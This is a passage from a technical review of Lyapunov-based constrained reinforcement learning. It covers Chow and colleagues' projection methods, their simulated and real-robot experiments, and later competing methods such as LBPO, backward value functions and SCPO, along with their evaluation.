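A robot's motor can apply any force within a range, so a linear program with one unknown per action no longer works. In their 2019 paper, Chow and colleagues therefore used policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the parameters $\theta$ of a policy network in the direction that lowers the estimated cost. They chose two common ones, DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), which can learn from old data, and PPO (proximal policy optimization), which learns from data just collected with the current policy. They added the Lyapunov condition to each in two ways.

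Parameter projection restricts the change in $\theta$. It approximates the Lyapunov condition in each state by a linear function of the change from the baseline's parameters $\theta_B$:

$$(\theta - \theta_B)^\top \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[Q_L(x,a)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

A robot has infinitely many possible states, so the algorithm averages this condition over states from sampled runs. With a discount factor, $\varepsilon$ is the constant $(1-\gamma)(d_0 - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(x_0))$, so the ordinary constraint cost to come, $Q_D$, can take the place of $Q_L$. Let $v$ be the gradient of the policy's expected $Q_D$ with respect to $\theta$, averaged over the sampled states. Dividing the averaged condition by $1-\gamma$ and rearranging gives

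$$\mathcal{D}_{\pi_B}(x_0) + \frac{(\theta-\theta_B)^\top v}{1-\gamma} \le d_0.$$

The left-hand side is a linear estimate of the new policy's total constraint cost, and CPO uses the same inequality. Parameter projection omits CPO's line search, which shortens a proposed update until it passes a check on sampled data. Chow and colleagues present the shared inequality as a sign that their framework includes CPO as a special case. But averaging also removes the main feature of the 2018 method, the separate condition in each state, so caution in one state can again offset extra risk in another.

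Action projection keeps the separate conditions. It uses the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, which replaces an unacceptable action with the nearest acceptable one. Their layer limits a safety signal one step ahead, while the Lyapunov version limits the expected constraint cost over the rest of the run. Let $g$ be the gradient of $Q_L$ with respect to the action, taken at the baseline's action $\pi_B(x)$. An action $a$ is acceptable if $g^\top(a - \pi_B(x)) \le \varepsilon$. If the network proposes $\pi_\theta(x)$, the nearest acceptable action is

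$$a = \pi_\theta(x) - \lambda g, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\; \frac{g^\top\big(\pi_\theta(x)-\pi_B(x)\big)-\varepsilon}{g^\top g}\right).$$

Suppose the baseline's action is 0, the gradient is 2 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The condition $2a \le 0.5$ allows actions up to 0.25. If the network proposes 1, then $\lambda = (2 - 0.5)/4 = 0.375$, and the corrected action is $1 - 0.375 \times 2 = 0.25$.

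The 2019 paper has a plus sign before $\lambda g$, which would change the proposed value from 1 to 1.75 and make the violation worse. The minus sign agrees with the proof by Dalal and colleagues and appears in the later published version by Chow, Nachum and colleagues, *Safe Policy Learning for Continuous Control*.

The formula is exact only if $Q_L$ is linear in the action. If $Q_L$ rises by $2a + 4a^2$, the supposedly acceptable action of 0.25 raises it by 0.75, which is 50% more than $\varepsilon$ allows. The published version adds a parameter $\eta$ that pulls the proposed action towards the baseline's before the correction, to make the linear approximation more accurate. With $\eta = 0.9$, the proposed action of 1 becomes 0.1, which needs no correction.

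Both versions of the paper also include a recovery rule. If an update produces an infeasible policy, the algorithm can temporarily ignore the objective and only reduce the constraint cost.

### Simulated robots

Chow and colleagues tested these methods on four tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, three of which came from Achiam and colleagues' work on CPO.

| Task | Reward | Constraint cost | Limit | Steps per run |
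|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-Safe | a two-legged robot runs fast | 1 per step at a speed above 1 | 50 | 200 |
| Point-Circle | a point mass moves around a wide circle | 1 per step outside a central strip | 7 | 65 |
| Point-Gather | a point mass collects 2 apples among 8 bombs | 1 per bomb | 4 (DDPG), 2 (PPO) | 15 |
| Ant-Gather | a four-legged robot collects 8 apples among 8 bombs | 1 per bomb | 10 (DDPG), 5 (PPO) | up to 500 |

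Some of these limits are loose. The cheetah may exceed its speed limit in a quarter of its steps. In Ant-Gather, the DDPG version cannot exceed its limit of 10 unless bombs reappear after the robot collects them.

Over 10 random seeds per method, the Lyapunov methods soon brought the constraint cost below the limit and kept it there. The unconstrained algorithms exceeded the limits, and the Lagrangian method hovered around them. Action projection often learned faster than parameter projection and had fewer violations. The DDPG versions mostly learned faster than the PPO versions, but the PPO versions controlled the constraint cost better.

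The appendix of the 2019 paper by Chow and colleagues compares the Lyapunov methods with the Lagrangian method in more detail, on all four tasks with both DDPG and PPO. In six of the eight cases, the Lagrangian method either had clearly lower returns than one of the Lyapunov methods or exceeded the limit during training when the Lyapunov methods did not. On Point-Circle, it did about as well on both measures with PPO, and had much higher returns but more violations with DDPG.

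The experiments provide less evidence about CPO because Chow and colleagues did not run the original algorithm. They used the PPO version of parameter projection instead, to avoid the extra computation of the line search and to compare methods that all train in the same way. Their finding that action projection did better than CPO is therefore a comparison between their own two methods, and the one standing in for CPO lacks the line search, which would have rejected some bad updates.

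For every method, they also searched over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, including whether to use the recovery rule, and reported the best result. This treats the methods equally, but each setting requires a training run, and some runs may be unsafe. Engineers could not choose a robot's settings this way without a good simulator.

### Robot navigation

In the last set of experiments, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away without a map. Its laser scanner detected obstacles up to 5 metres away. The robot trained in a simulated building of 22 by 18 metres, with noise added to its sensors and motion. The constraint cost depended on its speed during collisions, so the robot could brush against a wall but not ram it. A run counted as a success if the robot reached the goal before using up the constraint budget of 100.

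The Lyapunov methods had higher success rates than the unconstrained and Lagrangian methods. But every method, including the Lyapunov ones, ended training with an average constraint cost above 100. Chow and colleagues blame errors in the networks' estimates, the randomness of the task and a limit that was too strict. They add that meeting a constraint in real-world problems usually takes much more training data than maximising reward. In the published version, they say only that the strict limit is "possibly" the reason.

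They could have checked that explanation by training a policy to minimise the constraint cost alone, which is the method's own first step, but they report no such test. If that policy had also stayed above 100, the limit might have been unattainable. The physical meaning of 100 is also unclear. By the appendix's formula, a run's total constraint cost is roughly the robot's speed during contact, averaged over the whole run. The real robot's top speed is about 2 metres per second, so the limit is probably on a different scale.

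Chow et al. then tested the trained policies in a simulated building of 60 by 47 metres, about seven times the floor area, with goals up to 15 metres away. Success rates fell with distance for all methods, but the two Lyapunov methods kept higher success rates and lower constraint costs than the other two.

For the final trial, the researchers ran the policy trained with DDPG and action projection on a real Fetch robot, which weighs 150 kilograms. The robot did 12 navigation tasks five times each in a working office, covering 500 metres in total. According to Chow and colleagues, it reliably avoided both fixed obstacles like furniture and people walking into its path. It wobbled more than in simulation, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor. Several times, when it found no clear path, it stopped instead of squeezing past an obstacle, which they describe as the behaviour they wanted.

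The trial shows that a policy trained in simulation could work on a heavy robot among people. It does not show that the Lyapunov condition caused the robot's cautious driving, because no other policy was tested on the same routes, and an unconstrained or Lagrangian policy might have stopped in the same places. It also does not test safety during learning, since the robot was no longer learning. Sixty runs are too few to establish a low accident rate. Even sixty independent runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 5% per run.

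The published version is more cautious about safety in general. In the 2019 abstract, the authors promised interaction "only through safe policies", but in the later one they wrote "near-safe". They also state in the published text that the algorithms have "no provable safety guarantee" because the algorithms do not account for errors in the networks' estimates.

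## Tests by other researchers and later methods

### SDDPG on harder tasks

Sikchi and colleagues ran the most direct outside test of the Lyapunov approach. They compared SDDPG, the 2019 version for continuous actions, with their own method, Lyapunov barrier policy optimization (LBPO). The original SDDPG code was unavailable, so they wrote their own implementation of SDDPG using action projection.

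The comparison used Safety Gym, a set of 12 simulated tasks from OpenAI. A robot has to reach a series of goals, or push a box to them, among obstacles that add to its constraint cost. The limit on this cost is 25 per run of 1,000 steps. The robot is Point, which drives and turns; Car, which has to coordinate two driven wheels; or Doggo, which walks on four legs. Sikchi and colleagues trained each method for 20 million steps with three random seeds. They started all the safety methods from the same policy, which they had trained to minimise the constraint cost alone.

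The table shows how many of the policies used during training exceeded the limit. The averages cover the eight Point and Car tasks. The last column compares the final policy's return with that of unconstrained PPO, counting negative returns as zero.

| Method | Over the limit, PointGoal1 | PointGoal2 | PointPush1 | Average | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDDPG | 78% | 98% | 12% | 49% | 30% |
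| CPO | 79% | 75% | 14% | 55% | 21% |
| Lagrangian method (PPO) | 48% | 60% | 51% | 53% | 47% |
| LBPO | 4% | 34% | 0% | 6% | 38% |

SDDPG did much worse here than in Chow and colleagues' own experiments. It exceeded the limit almost as often as the Lagrangian method and earned less reward.

On PointGoal2, even training on the constraint cost alone did not produce a feasible policy, so SDDPG started without the safe baseline it needs. Feasible policies seem to exist for this task, since about two thirds of LBPO's policies were under the limit. If PointGoal2 is excluded, SDDPG's average falls to 42%.

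On the four Doggo tasks, SDDPG never exceeded the limit, but it earned at most 0.3% of the unconstrained return. LBPO earned at most 1.2%. A robot that hardly moves is unlikely to hit much, so these tasks provide little evidence about either method.

The share of policies over the limit is also a harsh measure for a method that uses its whole budget. It counts a policy that averages 25.1 the same as one that averages 100, and a method that targets the limit exactly will slightly exceed it about half the time. The training curves would better show how much harm the agents did.

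### A barrier in place of a projection

SDDPG leaves an action alone until its estimated constraint cost exceeds the baseline's by more than $\varepsilon$, and then corrects it. LBPO instead adds a penalty that grows as the action approaches this threshold:

$$\psi = -\beta \log\Big(\varepsilon - \big(Q_D(x,\pi_\theta(x)) - Q_D(x,\pi_B(x))\big)\Big).$$

The penalty goes to infinity when the difference reaches $\varepsilon$. The parameter $\beta$ sets how early the agent becomes cautious.

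In practice, LBPO uses only the gradient of the barrier $\psi$ at the baseline policy, where the difference is zero. That gradient is $\beta/\varepsilon$ times the gradient of $Q_D$, so the barrier works like a Lagrange multiplier equal to $\beta/\varepsilon$. Unlike an ordinary multiplier, it rises before the policy exceeds the limit, because $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the unused budget does. With $\beta = 0.005$ and a discount factor of 0.99, the multiplier is 0.05 when 10 units of the budget are unused and 5 when only 0.1 is unused. A line search then shortens the update until it meets the Lyapunov condition and stays close to the old policy.

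This early caution leaves room for errors in the cost estimates. Sikchi and colleagues tested this on a small problem in which a point moves around a plane for ten steps. Its distance from the start counts as both reward and constraint cost, so the best policy is exactly at the cost limit. As they reduced the number of samples used to estimate $Q_D$, violations rose quickly for SDDPG and CPO but much less for LBPO.

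### How much of the safety comes from recovery

SDDPG and CPO both have a recovery rule for policies that exceed the constraint limit. Sikchi and colleagues suspected that this rule explained most of the two methods' safety. To test this, they built BACKTRACK, a method that relies only on this rule for safety. It maximises reward when the policy is within the limit and minimises constraint cost when the policy exceeds it.

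They conclude that BACKTRACK is competitive with both methods, and that recovery alone is enough to explain those methods' results. Their data only partly support this. Over the eight Point and Car tasks, 68% of BACKTRACK's policies exceeded the limit, compared with 49% for SDDPG and 55% for CPO. SDDPG had fewer violations than BACKTRACK on six of the eight tasks, including CarPush2, where the rates were 23% and 79%. So the Lyapunov condition probably prevented some violations. It may also have reduced reward, since BACKTRACK's average return was 45% of the unconstrained return, compared with 30% for SDDPG.

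A method whose policies break the limit half the time depends heavily on the recovery rule. In the first 400 updates, SDDPG and CPO often used that rule about as many times as BACKTRACK did.

The SDDPG figures may not be conclusive, because the researchers who reimplemented it were promoting a competing method, LBPO. They chose $\beta$ for LBPO separately for each task but report no similar search for SDDPG. Chow and colleagues had tuned every method they compared.

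The rebuilding also raised a problem, because each corrected policy depends on the previous baseline, which has its own correction, so an exact version would have to store every earlier policy. Sikchi and colleagues instead trained a network to imitate the corrected policy, as the 2018 algorithms do, and they blame imitation errors for frequent violations. Some of the 49% may come from this step, and better imitation might lower that figure. But anyone who uses action projection with neural networks has to deal with this step.

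### Counting the harm already done

Satija, Amortila and Pineau (2020), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions*, kept the idea of one condition per state but dropped the Lyapunov function. Their method estimates how much constraint cost the agent has already incurred, on average, by the time it reaches a state. Call this estimate $B(x)$. The new policy must then satisfy

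$$B(x) - d(x) + \sum_a \pi(a|x)\,Q_D(x,a) \le d_0$$

in every state. The left-hand side is the average harm so far plus the expected harm to come, and subtracting $d(x)$ avoids counting the current state twice. If the limit is 5 and the agent usually arrives in a harmless state with 3 collisions behind it, the policy may choose actions with up to 2 more expected collisions.

Learning $B$ is much like learning an ordinary value function, except that each update uses the estimate for the previous state instead of the next one. The same runs can train both.

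Satija and colleagues' method has no $\varepsilon$, so it does not need a linear program to choose one. This saves little computation in practice, because SDQN, SDPI and SDDPG already use a constant $\varepsilon$. Satija and colleagues report almost identical computing times for the two approaches with neural networks.

Omitting $\varepsilon$ also creates a problem. Suppose the agent reaches two crossings in a row, and going across either one adds 1 to the constraint cost. The budget is 0.5, and the baseline always goes around. At each crossing, the estimated harm so far and the baseline's future harm are both 0, so the condition allows the agent to go across with probability 0.5. If the agent does so at both crossings, its expected constraint cost is 1, twice the budget. This can happen because each condition is correct only if the policy does not change anywhere else. The Lyapunov conditions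 avoid the problem by dividing the unused budget between the states.

Satija and colleagues deal with the problem by assuming that the policy changes slowly. In every state, the total variation distance between one policy and the next may be at most

$$\frac{d_0 - \mathcal{D}_{\pi_k}(x_0)}{2 D_{\max} T^2},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $T$ is the length of a run. This is a very small number. In their own grid world, runs last up to 200 steps, a pit costs 10 and the limit is 20, so one update may move at most 0.0025% of the probability in a state. Switching fully from one action to another would take at least 40,000 updates.

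The proof that policies stay feasible uses only this bound on the size of the update. Any update within the bound keeps a feasible policy feasible, whether or not it meets the backward condition, so the theorem does not justify using the backward value function.

The theory also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. This assumption does not fit runs that end, and Satija and colleagues acknowledge a gap between it and their implementation.

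"Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions" presents its reliance on slow policy updates as an advantage over Chow and colleagues' assumption that the baseline is close to an unknown optimal policy. Slow updates can be enforced, but Chow and colleagues need their assumption only for their optimality theorems, and the backward method has no such theorems.

The experiments favour the backward method more clearly. On a 12 by 12 grid with pits in 30% of the squares, the limit of 20 allowed two pits per run. Over 20 random seeds, the backward method kept to the limit better than the Lyapunov method but had somewhat lower returns. Satija and colleagues then ran both methods with 10 seeds on each of three simulated robot tasks: Point-Gather, Point-Circle and the cheetah with a speed limit. The backward method again kept to the limits much better, especially when they combined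 it with A2C, a simpler policy-gradient algorithm than PPO. They published these results only as learning curves, without a table, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

The exception was Point-Circle with PPO. Some runs ended with a good, feasible policy, but others went over the limit and the recovery rule couldn't bring them back under it.

All these runs started from a random policy, which violates the assumptions of both methods. The researchers who ran this comparison were proposing a competing method, as were those who produced the Safety Gym results. Even so, two separate groups found that the Lyapunov method exceeded its limits more than would be expected from Chow and colleagues' experiments.

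### Starting without a safe policy

Later authors' most direct practical objection is that the method needs a feasible baseline policy. Mhamed and Gu argue that such a policy can be hard to create and that the Lyapunov approach therefore always needs another optimiser alongside it.

Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021), in *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, tried to remove the requirement by adding two parts to SDQN. One is a memory of the run so far, built with a Transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The other is a group of networks that predict how likely a planned sequence of actions is to violate the constraint. The agent picks the actions with the lowest weighted sum of the networks' average prediction and how much their predictions differ, which indicates uncertainty.

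Jeddi and colleagues tested an extended version of SDQN on grid worlds, one of which had eight moving obstacles and let the agent see only part of the map. SDQN found a safe policy only at the end of training, while the extended version stayed within the safety limit from the early episodes and earned more reward. This is useful evidence about SDQN because it started from a random policy, as it had in Chow and colleagues' own tests.

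The explanation for the improvement is less convincing. Jeddi and colleagues set the weight on disagreement to −2000, a negative value that makes the agent prefer uncertain actions. They justify a low weight by saying that SDQN already guarantees safe exploration, but that guarantee requires the safe starting policy they wanted to do without. They also do not explain how networks that learn from past violations can give good warnings in the first episodes. They did not test the memory and the action selection separately, so either could be responsible for the result.

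In their method, SCPO, Mhamed and Gu replaced the Lyapunov function with a "safety critic", a network that estimates the probability that a run will stay within the budget after a given action. SCPO multiplies the action's reward by this probability raised to a power $k$. If the probability is one half, the action keeps half of its reward at $k=1$ and about 6% at $k=4$. The agent also tracks its constraint cost so far, so the budget applies to each run instead of the average over runs.

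The power needs tuning. If no policy is certain to stay within the budget, a very large $k$ cancels all the reward.

On four simulated tasks with a rolling ball, SCPO got below the safety limit faster than four other methods, including CPO and a Lagrangian method. Its returns were similar to theirs on most tasks and much higher on one. SCPO can start from a random policy, but its first policies still exceeded the limit. The main comparison did not include the Lyapunov methods.

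### Limiting the probability of a disaster

For some hazards, such as a robot arm hitting a person, a budget for total harm makes little sense, and what matters is the probability that the event happens at all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) applies the 2018 construction to this problem, using the same extra bit of memory as Chow and colleagues' appendix.

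Their agent's only task is to find every state from which it can avoid the hazard with at least, say, 80% probability. The method sets $\varepsilon$ small enough for the worst state in the current safe set, so the next policy is safe from every state in that set. With exact estimates, the safe set can therefore grow but never shrink.

A cautious policy rarely visits the edge of the safe set, where the agent has the most to learn. Huh and Yang therefore collect data with a second policy, which in each state uses the most dangerous mix of actions that the Lyapunov condition allows.

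They first tested the method on a simple system in which the agent controls the acceleration of an object. On average, it identified 44% of the safe states, compared with 34% for ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that here minimised the danger. In a test with neural networks and a simulated two-jointed arm, the method wrongly classified 4.1% of all states as safe, compared with 7.3% for the ordinary algorithm. Without the exploratory policy, the method wrongly classified 5.2% as safe.

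These results show a better map of the safe states. They are weaker evidence of safety during learning, because the ordinary algorithm also stayed within the required probability on the simple system. For the arm, Huh and Yang replaced the strict condition with a learned penalty for each state, so the guarantee no longer holds.

### Cooling and power systems

A data centre's cooling controller can save energy by cooling less, but it must not let the servers overheat. Cao and colleagues proposed a Lyapunov-based controller for this problem in 2023. According to Kushwaha and Biron's *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), the controller limits the Lyapunov drift, the change in the Lyapunov function from one step to the next. When PPO proposes an action that breaks the limit, the controller projects it onto the safe set. This resembles SDDPG's action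 projection, but the drift limit is closer to the older use of Lyapunov functions in control.

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a different method in a real data centre. The controller learned from existing operating data instead of by trial and error. In 2,000 hours of experiments, it cut the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21% without violating any safety limit. Learning from existing data avoids unsafe exploration, provided that the data cover enough situations.

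Researchers still use the Lyapunov approach for power systems. *Lyapunov-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Energy Management* applies it to microgrids, which are small local power networks, and adds a separate optimisation model that checks each energy plan and corrects unsafe ones, so safety does not depend on the learned policy alone.

### Where the approach stands

Kushwaha and Biron treat the 2018 and 2019 papers as an early departure from most work on Lyapunov functions in reinforcement learning, which aims to show that a system settles at a target state. Many of the newer methods they review have returned to that aim. Since 2022, the most active area has been methods that combine a Lyapunov function with a barrier function, which marks the edge of a safe region and limits how fast the system may approach it. These methods try to keep the system inside the region at every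 moment, which Kushwaha and Biron point out is a stronger requirement than a limit on expected total cost.

Barrier methods don't solve the budget problem that Chow and colleagues worked on. A barrier can keep a robot away from a wall, but it does not by itself determine how the robot should use an allowance of five light collisions. Methods that combine Lyapunov and barrier conditions also run into cases where no action satisfies both.

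According to Kushwaha and Biron, the main open problem for Lyapunov methods is whether the Lyapunov condition remains valid when neural networks estimate the Lyapunov function and the agent meets situations unlike its training data. They consider systems with many variables or a partly hidden state the biggest obstacle to wider use of any of these methods.
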